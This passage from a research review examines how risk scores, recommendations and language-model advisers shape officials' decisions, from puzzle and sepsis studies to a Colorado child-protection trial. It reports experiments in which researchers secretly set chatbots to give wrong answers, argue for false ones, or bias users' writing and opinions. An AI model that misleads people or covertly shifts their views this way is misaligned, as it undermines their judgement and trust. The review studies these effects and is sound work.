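| Recommendation with exploration | The answer and a way to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | A way to explore evidence and uncertainty | −0.09 (could be due to chance) |

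Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so an ordinary evaluation would have found the five designs equivalent. But all three groups that received recommendations had a lower criterion than the group without software. The shift was largest in the group given an explanation, even though designers often add explanations to help people question the advice. Letting people explore other interpretations did not cancel the effect of the recommendation. If the same is true in an office, listing alternatives beneath a recommendation may not restore the judgement a caseworker would have made without one.

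Sensitivity improved in all groups between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, most of all among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion further over that period, while the evidence-only group and the group without software did not. Exploring the evidence took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation, a difference that would matter a great deal in an office with many cases waiting.

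The shift to a lower criterion, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", can make decisions better or worse, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. They estimated the starting criterion at 1.16, so people without a recommendation leaned strongly towards saying that there was no theme. For a person with a sensitivity of 1 (assumed here for illustration), that criterion means finding about 25% of the real themes and accepting about 5% of the false ones. Lowering it by 0.34 would raise these rates to about 37% and 9%. That is an improvement if both mistakes are equally bad, but it may well be harmful in a forensic laboratory, where accepting a false match may put an innocent person under suspicion.

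The evidence for the design without a recommendation is also weaker than the table suggests. Benk and Miller compared each design with the group that had no software, but reported no direct test of evidence alone against a recommendation. The two shifts, −0.09 and −0.19, each have a standard error of 0.06, so the 0.10 difference between them could easily be due to chance.

They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about this kind of puzzle had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. But the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles. Doctors and judges have professional standards about how much evidence is enough, which may make their criterion harder to move.

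### Informing doctors without telling them what to do

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach with intensive care professionals. They treated a decision aid as separate pieces of information, each of which may influence a different part of a person's reasoning. They studied sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. Doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give these patients, when to remove it with diuretics, and when to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

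The software compared each patient with the 100 most similar cases it could find in hospital records. From these it produced eight kinds of cue:

- the features that the patient shared with similar patients
- the features that were unusual
- the risk of an outcome, such as death
- whether that risk differed between treatment plans
- how often other doctors had chosen a plan
- whether most of them had agreed on one
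- the mention of a possible plan
- a recommended plan

The last of these is ordinary advice, and a doctor could easily take some of the others as advice too. The researchers first observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the clinicians. They then asked 25 physicians completing their specialist training to think aloud while using patient records to decide how to treat four patients. Each physician had a version of the software for three patients and no software for the other.

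One patient, whom the researchers called Richard, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had too much fluid in his body. Every version of the software for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those decided to give them. Only one of the six physicians without software considered them. This is fairly direct evidence that a decision aid can widen the options a professional considers. The researchers did not measure the quality of any decision, so the result does not show that Richard would have done better with diuretics. His own doctors had chosen to give no fluids and continue several vasopressors.

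Another cue led most of the physicians who saw it to check the evidence for themselves. For a patient called Deborah, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, which can make extra fluid dangerous, but her notes also said that a recent scan had shown no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more information to resolve the contradiction and decided that, despite the flag, she could tolerate more fluid.

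Information about colleagues had a more ambiguous effect. One physician wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, then saw that "pretty much nobody did that" and looked for another plan. For another patient, many physicians were choosing between fluids and vasopressors, and everyone who saw that most doctors had not used vasopressors chose fluids. A doctor may reasonably learn from what colleagues do, but showing the usual choice can work much like a default, especially if the doctor expects to have to defend an unusual one. Physicians in the study could ignore this information without consequences.

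Sometimes the software gave physicians more freedom by showing that the evidence did not favour any plan. When different treatments made no clear difference to a patient's predicted risk, some physicians felt more comfortable choosing the one they normally used. A recommendation would have hidden the lack of a clear difference, because the software would have had to put one plan first.

Physicians also complained about options they considered unrealistic, and one asked why the software showed plans that no reasonable doctor would choose. More options do not always widen discretion in practice, because each one takes time to consider. The physicians mostly wanted help with decisions where guidelines were unclear and doctors differed. For routine decisions, they wanted the software to confirm that they were following the guidelines.

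### Judging before or after seeing the advice

Some of the physicians said they would want to see the unusual features of a case only after forming their own impression. One wanted to "look through first myself" before anyone described the patient's condition. Asking officials for a first judgement before they see the advice is based on the same idea.

People don't weigh information perfectly, so the order in which a screener reads a file and sees the advice can affect her decision, even when she ends up with the same information. Seeing the advice first can influence which facts she looks for, or lead her not to read the file at all. If she reads the file first, she may want to defend the opinion she has already formed. Asking for a first judgement should therefore protect her from bad advice, but it may also lead her to reject good advice. Sivaraman and colleagues raise this second problem,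 suggesting that recommendations may fail to influence experts who see them only after making up their minds.

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment in which 124 Dutch police officers each responded to up to three imaginary crimes: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations, and a mock-up of software that the police were developing recommended one of them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which location most police would prefer. For the cash machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway, because these robbers usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the software recommended the preferred location or the other one, and whether it gave a reason.

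Officers trusted the advice more when it matched what police usually think. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was about 5.3 for advice that matched and between 4.7 and 5.0 for advice that did not. Giving a reason for the advice made no clear difference. Officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers tend to accept information that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias) rather than trust computers blindly.

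The conclusion is somewhat stronger than the data support. Officers did not dismiss advice that went against professional opinion, since they rated their trust in it above the middle of the scale. The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Each extra point of trust raised the odds of following the advice by about 28%, but average trust in the two kinds of advice differed by less than 0.4 points. If conflict with professional opinion affected behaviour only through trust, it would reduce the odds of officers following the advice by about 9%.

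The study also cannot show how often the software influenced the officers who followed it, because an officer who goes to the motorway after the software recommends it may have intended to go there anyway. The researchers did not ask for each officer's first judgement. They had included a group that received no recommendation, which could have shown which location officers chose on their own, but they left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses.

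Neither the police experiment nor the intensive-care study randomly varied whether people made a judgement before or after seeing the advice, and the physicians could look at the software whenever they liked. The two studies make it plausible that judging first preserves an official's independence and limits what advice can add, but they do not show how large either effect is. An agency that wants both independence and useful advice might ask the official for a first judgement and then show her evidence she has missed, rather than a bare answer that she can only accept or reject.

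### Better results from fewer choices

If professionals tend to set aside advice that contradicts them, a designer might remove the worst options instead of giving advice. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. Its users must choose from a shortlist. This restricts people more than a default, which leaves the other options available.

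In one experiment, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 squares, some of which were burning. At each step the player could put out one burning square, and then the fire spread at random to some neighboring healthy squares. A square burned out after three steps if the player didn't put it out. The aim was to save as many squares as possible.

The researchers had trained a program to play the same game. At each step, the program gave every burning square a value for how useful it would be to put out, and the system rescaled these values so that the best square had 1 and the worst had 0. The system then offered the player every square whose value was within a set distance of the best. If five burning squares have values of 1, 0.95, 0.92, 0.6 and 0, a distance of 0.1 lets the player choose among the first three. A distance of 0 allows only the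 best square, which amounts to letting the program play, and a distance of 1 allows every burning square.

The shortlist therefore gives the player a choice when several squares are almost equally good, but may contain only one square when it is much better than the rest. The system also adds a small random amount to every value except the highest, so that a tiny change in the permitted distance does not change the results abruptly. This helps a search algorithm find the best distance by trying different settings and concentrating on those that work well. Since the search includes both full control by the person and full control by the program, the best setting should do at least as well on average as either.

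The best results came from a distance of around 0.1. Players with the shortlist did about 30% better than players who could choose any burning square, and about 2% better than the program on its own. For every 100 squares that caught fire when people played alone, roughly 72 caught fire when the program played and 70 when people chose from the program's shortlist. Most of the improvement therefore came from excluding choices that the program rated as poor, and a smaller part came from letting people choose among the rest.

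The shortlist narrowed discretion in the sense used here, because it reduced the options and made it impossible to depart from them. It also improved the results, so evidence of narrowing is not by itself evidence of harm. In McLaughlin and Spiess's basic model, a penalty for departing from the advice never helps, but the model assumes that people weigh their information correctly. The players in the forest often chose badly, and removing bad choices helped them.

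The result depends heavily on the task. In the game, everyone agreed that fewer burning squares were better, and the program had learned which actions achieved that. A child-protection agency that removed the support service from a screener's list because it seldom reduced foster care placements would also be deciding that avoiding placements mattered more than feeding a hungry child. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one toy game and that serious uses would have to account for safety and fairness. A safer version for an office might hide poor options at first but let the official restore one with a click, though it might not produce the same gain.

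### Short tasks, lay participants and low stakes

Green and Chen's participants spent an average of 19 minutes on the experiment, and Benk and Miller's typically took 35, but an official may use the same software for years. She might learn where it goes wrong, or she might stop checking because it has usually been right. The word puzzles suggest that people can change how much evidence they require within 20 cases, but the puzzles cannot show where that change would stop. Selten and colleagues note that overreliance on computers appears mainly in fields such as aviation, where people have worked with reliable systems for a long time. Police officers who are sceptical of new software may become less so after five years of good advice.

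Most of the participants were also members of the public. Green and Chen argue that this matters less than it seems to, because earlier research found that judges share many of the biases of laypeople and that financial professionals can be even more averse to losses. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced hypothetical defendants, and seeing a risk score made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. The experiment did not establish whether the score changed the judges' estimates of risk or the importance they gave to risk. Other research that Green and Chen cite found that experts sometimes catch software errors in practice, but can also make less use of good forecasts than laypeople do. It is therefore hard to say whether experiments with the public exaggerate or understate the effects on officials.

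Low stakes are a more specific problem. No participant had a supervisor who would ask about an override or a newspaper that would report a failed release, so these experiments reveal little about how fear of blame narrows discretion, which is central to the formal models. People may also take less care when nobody will go to jail, and follow a recommendation they would have checked at work. These distortions work in opposite directions, because real consequences could make an official examine the advice more closely but also make her more afraid to reject it.

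The experiments were also limited by their software, which showed prepared scores, answers or displays. Some versions let people explore the evidence, but none could hold a conversation about the case. A chatbot can respond to an objection or suggest an idea that nobody prepared in advance, so it may influence people's opinions quite differently.

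## Experiments with language models as advisers

If the call screener asks a language model what to do about the hungry seven-year-old, it might produce a paragraph that mentions the old investigation, leaves out the mother's new night shifts, and gives two reasons for sending an investigator. If she asks about the support service instead, it produces an argument about that too. An agency can change the recommendation attached to a risk score without changing the evidence, but in a paragraph of advice the evidence is already framed, because the choice of facts favours one course of action.

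The screener could also ask a language model for things that no score can provide, such as the best case against her own plan or a list of services that suit a parent who works nights. Researchers have tested whether people use such text to broaden their thinking or mostly accept it. Nearly all the participants were students or members of the public, so the experiments are better evidence about people in general than about trained officials.

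### Accepting a chatbot's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but stays in charge.

The researchers tested the idea with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory each tried seven such puzzles. A third worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong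 answer to others.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

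The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so many who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have given it anyway. The drop in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles, and people opened the chatbot for 53% of them. Assuming the chatbot had no effect when it stayed closed, about 27 in every 100 consultations turned a right answer into a wrong one. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the consultation, so it is unclear how many of the people whose answers changed this way had solved the puzzle and then deferred, and how many never tried to solve it.

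Participants with the chatbot also did slightly better overall. With half of its answers right, they solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. On the same figures, they would have broken even if the chatbot had been right only about 36% of the time. That threshold is so low because the puzzles are designed to fool people. Still, people can make better decisions by giving up much of their own reasoning.

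A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 47% to 33%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. The overloaded official whom Lipsky described may therefore gain a lot from a good adviser and lose a lot from a bad one.

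In a third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They overrode wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. Shaw and Nave conclude that incentives and feedback reduce cognitive surrender but do not eliminate it.

Incentives and feedback raised accuracy from 31% to 46% when people received wrong advice, but they also raised it from 42% to 64% on the puzzle people had to solve alone. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points without incentives and feedback, and by about 19 with them. The increase may be due to chance, since each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful.

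Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents to managers the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The evidence comes from seven puzzles, each with one right answer, and cannot support such a broad claim. When an official chooses between an investigation and a support service, there is no known right answer, and two careful people may disagree.

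### Declining to answer

An unsure official can often put off a decision. The screener can call the school again in a week or ask a colleague. Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers, so *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot affects people's willingness to withhold an answer.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could decline any question. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions that people declined.

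| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2: on request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: on request, with reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3: on request, with reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% |
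| 4: shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4: shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, without money at stake, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Money made people more careful about the advice. They requested it for an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and answered 17% correctly instead of 10%. But money had little effect on how often people with access to the AI declined to answer.

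Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. With 10 cents to gain or lose, it pays to answer whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Someone who believed that chatbots usually answer film questions correctly had good reason to answer, so their mistake may have been that belief rather than a reduced willingness to admit ignorance.

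Either way, the participants used fewer of their options. They could still decline, with no greater penalty than before, but they almost stopped doing so. An office equivalent would be a screener who used to phone the school when a report was unclear and now acts on the first plausible paragraph.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people trust a bad adviser less after seeing it fail over a series of conversations. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser running on GPT-4.5 and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time and allowed it to give false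 information.

The adviser was right in all of the first four conversations for some students, in half of them for others, and in none for the rest. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student about a question the student had been unsure of. It persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance because they were so unsure.

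The students had noticed the bad adviser's record. They rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.0 for the good adviser. Over the first four conversations, they had also become less willing to accept its answers when it disagreed with them. Yet most still gave in on the last question. Knowing that an adviser is unreliable may not protect people much when they have no firm opinion.

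The students could learn about the adviser only because the researchers gave them the correct answers. Jones and colleagues report that, across their four experiments, people with feedback accepted helpful advisers' answers 67% of the time and unhelpful advisers' answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not trust the helpful adviser more. Officials seldom get such quick and clear feedback. A screener who closes a report, for example, may hear nothing more about the child.

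The model persuaded people much more often in conversation than when they saw only a one-line statement of its answer. In an experiment with feedback, people accepted its answers 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. In the first experiment, it was no better at persuading students of true answers than of false ones. If a chatbot is equally persuasive when it is right and when it is wrong, an agency cannot rely on a long conversation to expose its mistakes.

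### Counter-arguments and common ground

The same persuasive ability could widen discretion if an agency used it to challenge officials' first judgements. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports an experiment in which younger and older adults decided whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and whether to push someone off a footbridge when that was the only way to stop the trolley. A language model then argued for the opposite choice. About 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the first dilemma and 37% in the second.

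The paper compares these figures with earlier research in which people typically gave other people's advice a weight of 20–30%. The two are not comparable, because that weight measures how far people move towards advice, while the new figures show how many people switched sides. The experiment also had no group that received counter-arguments from a person, so any decent argument for the other side might have had the same effect.

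A change of mind after an exchange with a model is also weak evidence that the exchange widened a person's discretion. The person may have been convinced by an argument they had not considered before, or may have given in to fluent writing. Someone who kept her original view might have learned the most if she could now explain its weaknesses. Researchers could measure widening by asking people to list the considerations on both sides before and after the exchange. For an official, it would also matter whether the software only presented the opposing case or made a recommendation that she had to justify rejecting.

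Language models can also bring in the views of other people. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a model as a mediator in experiments with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, and the model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse. The members criticised the draft and the model revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The successful statements included points from the minority as well as the majority.

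At a meeting about a child, a language model acting as mediator could help a nervous teacher raise her concern before a senior doctor dominates the discussion. The decision would then draw on more viewpoints. But the model also describes the disagreement, and people who accept its description may drop an objection that does not fit it. An agency could keep the original opinions with the joint statement so that an official reviewing the case later can see what people disagreed about.

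### More ideas each, fewer ideas together

Even if each person moves closer to the group's view for good reasons, the group ends up with a smaller range of opinions. A similar effect occurs when people ask a language model for ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some people wrote short stories with ideas from a language model and others wrote without them. Readers judged the stories with AI ideas to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more alike.

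Other studies have found mixed effects on the number and variety of ideas people produce. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a study of a design course in which language models helped groups of students produce more ideas and consider a broader range of solutions (Shaer and colleagues, 2024). This is consistent with Doshi and Hauser, because each group can consider a broader range while different groups' ideas become more alike. The survey also reports an experiment in which designers who used an AI image generator produced less varied and less original work than those who used Google Image Search or no tool (Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, 2024). Many copied elements of the generated images, so a tool that offers examples can also narrow individual work.

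An imaginary office shows how individual and collective variety can move in opposite directions. Four screeners consider what to do about the hungry boy, and each thinks of two options:

- Ana: an investigation, or free school breakfasts
- Ben: the support service, or a call to the boy's grandmother
- Chloe: a food bank, or childcare during the mother's night shifts
- Dev: a check on unclaimed benefits, or a visit to the school nurse

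Now each person in the office asks the same language model for ideas and gets the same four: an investigation, the support service, school breakfasts and a food bank. If they consider only this list, each person has four options instead of two, but the office as a whole has four instead of eight. If they write down their own ideas before asking, and keep them, they can add the model's ideas without reducing the office's range of options.

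| | Without the model | The model's list only | Own ideas, then the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Different options in the whole office | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The list probably helps a family that would have been assigned to Ana, but the family that would have been assigned to Chloe loses the offer of childcare, which only Chloe thought of and which would have dealt with the cause of the problem. The office also loses the chance to learn from her result and offer childcare to other families. If researchers asked each screener how many options she had considered, they would find only the improvement. Vredenburgh worries about the same moral dispositions spreading through an agency. The problem here is similar, except that the screeners may care about different things and still choose from the same list.

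Less variety would not hurt the office if the four missing ideas were useless. The size of the effect also depends on the software. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. A designer could therefore give different screeners different lists, but the agency would then have to explain why similar families heard about different services.

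More recent reviews largely agree with Doshi and Hauser. *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, for example, cites research in which AI increased the number of ideas but left their collective diversity unchanged or even reduced it. None of this research measured the options that officials consider, so the office example remains a hypothesis.

### Drafts that lead the writer

Officials often have to give written reasons for their decisions, and a language model can draft those reasons. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, built on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts and the views they expressed in a survey afterwards.

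*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, that found the same kind of shift on other issues. An AI assistant suggested biased completions for participants' sentences. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the average shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and reports that it occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

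In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions, which surprised the researchers because both methods have worked against misinformation. An agency should probably not expect much from a notice such as "this draft may contain bias".

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how such a shift might happen. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant and interviewed 19 other writers while replaying their sessions to them. A suggestion appeared when the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had worked out what to say next. Writers then decided whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of searching their memory for a point of their own. Even when they rewrote it, they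 often developed the idea it had introduced. The researchers call this "reactive writing".

The writers felt fully in control because they could edit or delete anything. They did have formal control over the text, but being able to edit it does not restore an idea that a suggestion interrupted. Similarly, an official who edits a draft refusal may improve every sentence without ever considering the reasons for approval.

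In the recorded sessions, people who saw suggestions about a topic were more likely to write about it, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for text that the writers had accepted from the assistant. Part of this link could run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who was about to discuss loneliness might have prompted a suggestion about loneliness. The interviews make it more plausible that the suggestions influenced the writers, but accounts from 19 people cannot show how much.

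In all three studies, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants. An ordinary assistant may have a weaker slant, or one that varies from case to case, and would then shift opinions less. An agency could still create a strong slant by accident, for example by giving its assistant a template for refusals but none for approvals.

Drafts may also affect how well officials can defend their decisions. Al-Refai and colleagues cite an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which students who wrote essays with a language model had more trouble recalling what they had just written. They also cite a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into analysis and more into managing and combining AI output. An official who barely remembers the reasons she signed will find it hard to explain them at an appeal, or to notice later that a new fact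 undermines them.

### Summaries and missing details

Leaving a fact out of a summary can change a decision as much as arguing for one in a draft, although the summary seems more neutral. Suppose the record of the hungry boy contains a complaint of neglect and, 80 pages later, a note that the complainant withdrew it. A summary that mentions only the complaint would mislead the screener, even though every sentence in it is accurate.

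There is less experimental evidence about summaries than about drafts and answers. Al-Refai and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to make the findings in their sources sound broader than they are. They also cite an experiment by Etkin and colleagues (2025) in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that summaries often omit details that careful readers need. Experienced officials may therefore lose more from a summary than their less skilled colleagues do.

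Comparing a summary with the full text is a strict test, because a busy official would not have read the whole record anyway. Researchers should instead compare ten minutes spent on the summary with ten minutes spent on the record. Officials might find more of the important facts with the summary, but everyone using the same software would find the same facts, whereas officials who skim the record may find different ones. Linking each sentence to the original page would make it easier to check what the summary includes, but would not help officials notice what it leaves out.

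### What a newer model changes

Newer models have replaced several of the models used in these experiments. Jakesch and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family, as did Bhat and colleagues. Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, and Jones and colleagues used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Tessler and colleagues adapted Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022.

The age of the model matters more for some results than for others. Shaw and Nave decided in advance which answers would be wrong, so their results depend on how readily people accept a fluent answer and little on how good GPT-4o was at puzzles. A newer model is unlikely to write less fluently. The similarity of people's ideas, by contrast, depends on how varied a model's suggestions are, so researchers would have to measure it again for each new model.

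Newer models also make fewer mistakes. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. People who accept such a model's answers will be right more often, but they may be less prepared for its remaining errors. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser that had been right four times in a row then argued for a false answer and persuaded 23 of the 24 students it advised.

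## Randomised trials in working institutions

Unlike laboratory participants, officials in a working agency have supervisors, legal duties and real cases. A few agencies have let researchers test a decision aid on live cases by randomly switching it on for some and off for others. These trials are the most direct evidence of whether a tool changes what officials do and what then happens to the people concerned, but they provide less evidence about why.

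### What random access can show

Suppose a child-protection agency tosses a coin for each reported family and gives its screeners a risk score only if the coin lands heads. The two groups of families will be alike on average in poverty, past abuse and everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from access to the score. Researchers call the effect of access the intention-to-treat effect. They estimate it by comparing all the families for whom a score was available with all the rest, whether or not anyone looked at the score. An agency needs to know this effect before it buys the tool, since its own staff may ignore the score too.

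The trial measures the effect of the whole package, not just the score. Along with the score, staff may get a coloured display, a training session, a manager who encourages them to use it, and time in the meeting to consider the family's past. If children do better, any of these could be the reason. To find the effect of a pre-ticked box, the agency would have to compare the same score with and without the box.

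Averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. If screeners investigate 30 of every 100 families both with and without the tool, they may be choosing the same kinds of families or quite different ones. Researchers see each family under only one condition, so they cannot tell which decisions the tool changed. Like a first judgement, the decisions on families without a score show what screeners would decide on their own, but only for the group as a whole.

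### Child protection in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to review new reports and agree unanimously on which families to investigate. For some families, a team member could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child, while the same screen showed no score for the others. Families stayed in their original group if someone reported them again.

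The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The software calculated it mainly from the household's earlier contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of this themselves. The software did not use the new allegation. The display showed the probability behind each score: under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. A score of 15 therefore meant that removal was unlikely, though the number may look alarming. Workers seem to have discussed only the number out of 20.

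The software gave no recommendation, and workers faced no consequences for ignoring it. They wrote down the score in 73% of the decisions where one was available, so they consulted it at least that often. They looked up the score only after someone had read the whole allegation aloud, so they could form an impression first, although nobody recorded that impression. The design could therefore widen discretion, in the sense used here, by adding evidence without making any choice harder.

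Grimon and Mills tracked the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower in the group with the tool, at about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The 90% confidence interval for the reduction is about 2% to 39%.

The researchers also combined injuries with five other signs of possible maltreatment, such as urgent admissions and exposure to drugs, in a single index of harm. The index was lower by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely children's values spread around the average). A difference of this size would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. But they had not specified in advance how to combine the six signs. The other methods they tried all showed less harm too, with differences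 that would arise by chance between about 4.5% and 10% of the time.

Much of the improvement may come from a small number of children avoiding severe harm. Grimon and Mills looked separately at the 1% of children with the highest values, about 47 children who were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the average. Access to the tool lowered a child's chance of being in this group from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or about 20 fewer children. If 20 of the roughly 2,600 children in the tool group each avoided harm of 6 standard deviations, that alone would lower the tool group's average by nearly 0.05 standard deviations. A result that depends on so few children could be quite different if another county repeated the trial.

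Errors in the software that assigned families to groups add to the uncertainty. The researchers excluded 238 children whose original group they no longer knew, and 80 others moved from the control group to the tool group during the trial. If none of these 80 children suffered harm, which is an extreme assumption, the effect falls to 0.04 and the probability of a chance result rises to 10%. The trial also found no clear change in repeat reports or in removals to foster care, though it was too small to provide much evidence about removals.

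### The same number of investigations

Teams investigated about 30% of the children whether or not they could see the scores, and in both groups they investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, by contrast, people who saw a score were more cautious than people who didn't, even when they perceived the same risk. The Colorado workers may have had less room to become more cautious because their budget and the law limited how many families they could investigate.

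There are good reasons not to follow this score closely. Whatever the household's history, state law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as sexual abuse within the family, and rules one out if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. The agency had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have told it little. A child at high risk is not necessarily the one an investigation would help most.

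If the number of investigations stayed the same, the tool probably helped by changing which families the teams chose to investigate. Grimon and Mills tested this by comparing the children whom teams decided not to investigate. The agency did little or nothing for most of these families, so the children's later hospital visits indicate how well the teams judged which children were safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the tool, although this result is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when teams did not. The investigators did not have the tool, so the difference probably reflects the teams' choice of families.

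If this is right, ordinary monitoring would have missed the benefit, because neither the investigation rate nor the link between the score and the decision changed. A manager who checked only how often workers acted on high scores would have concluded that they were ignoring the software.

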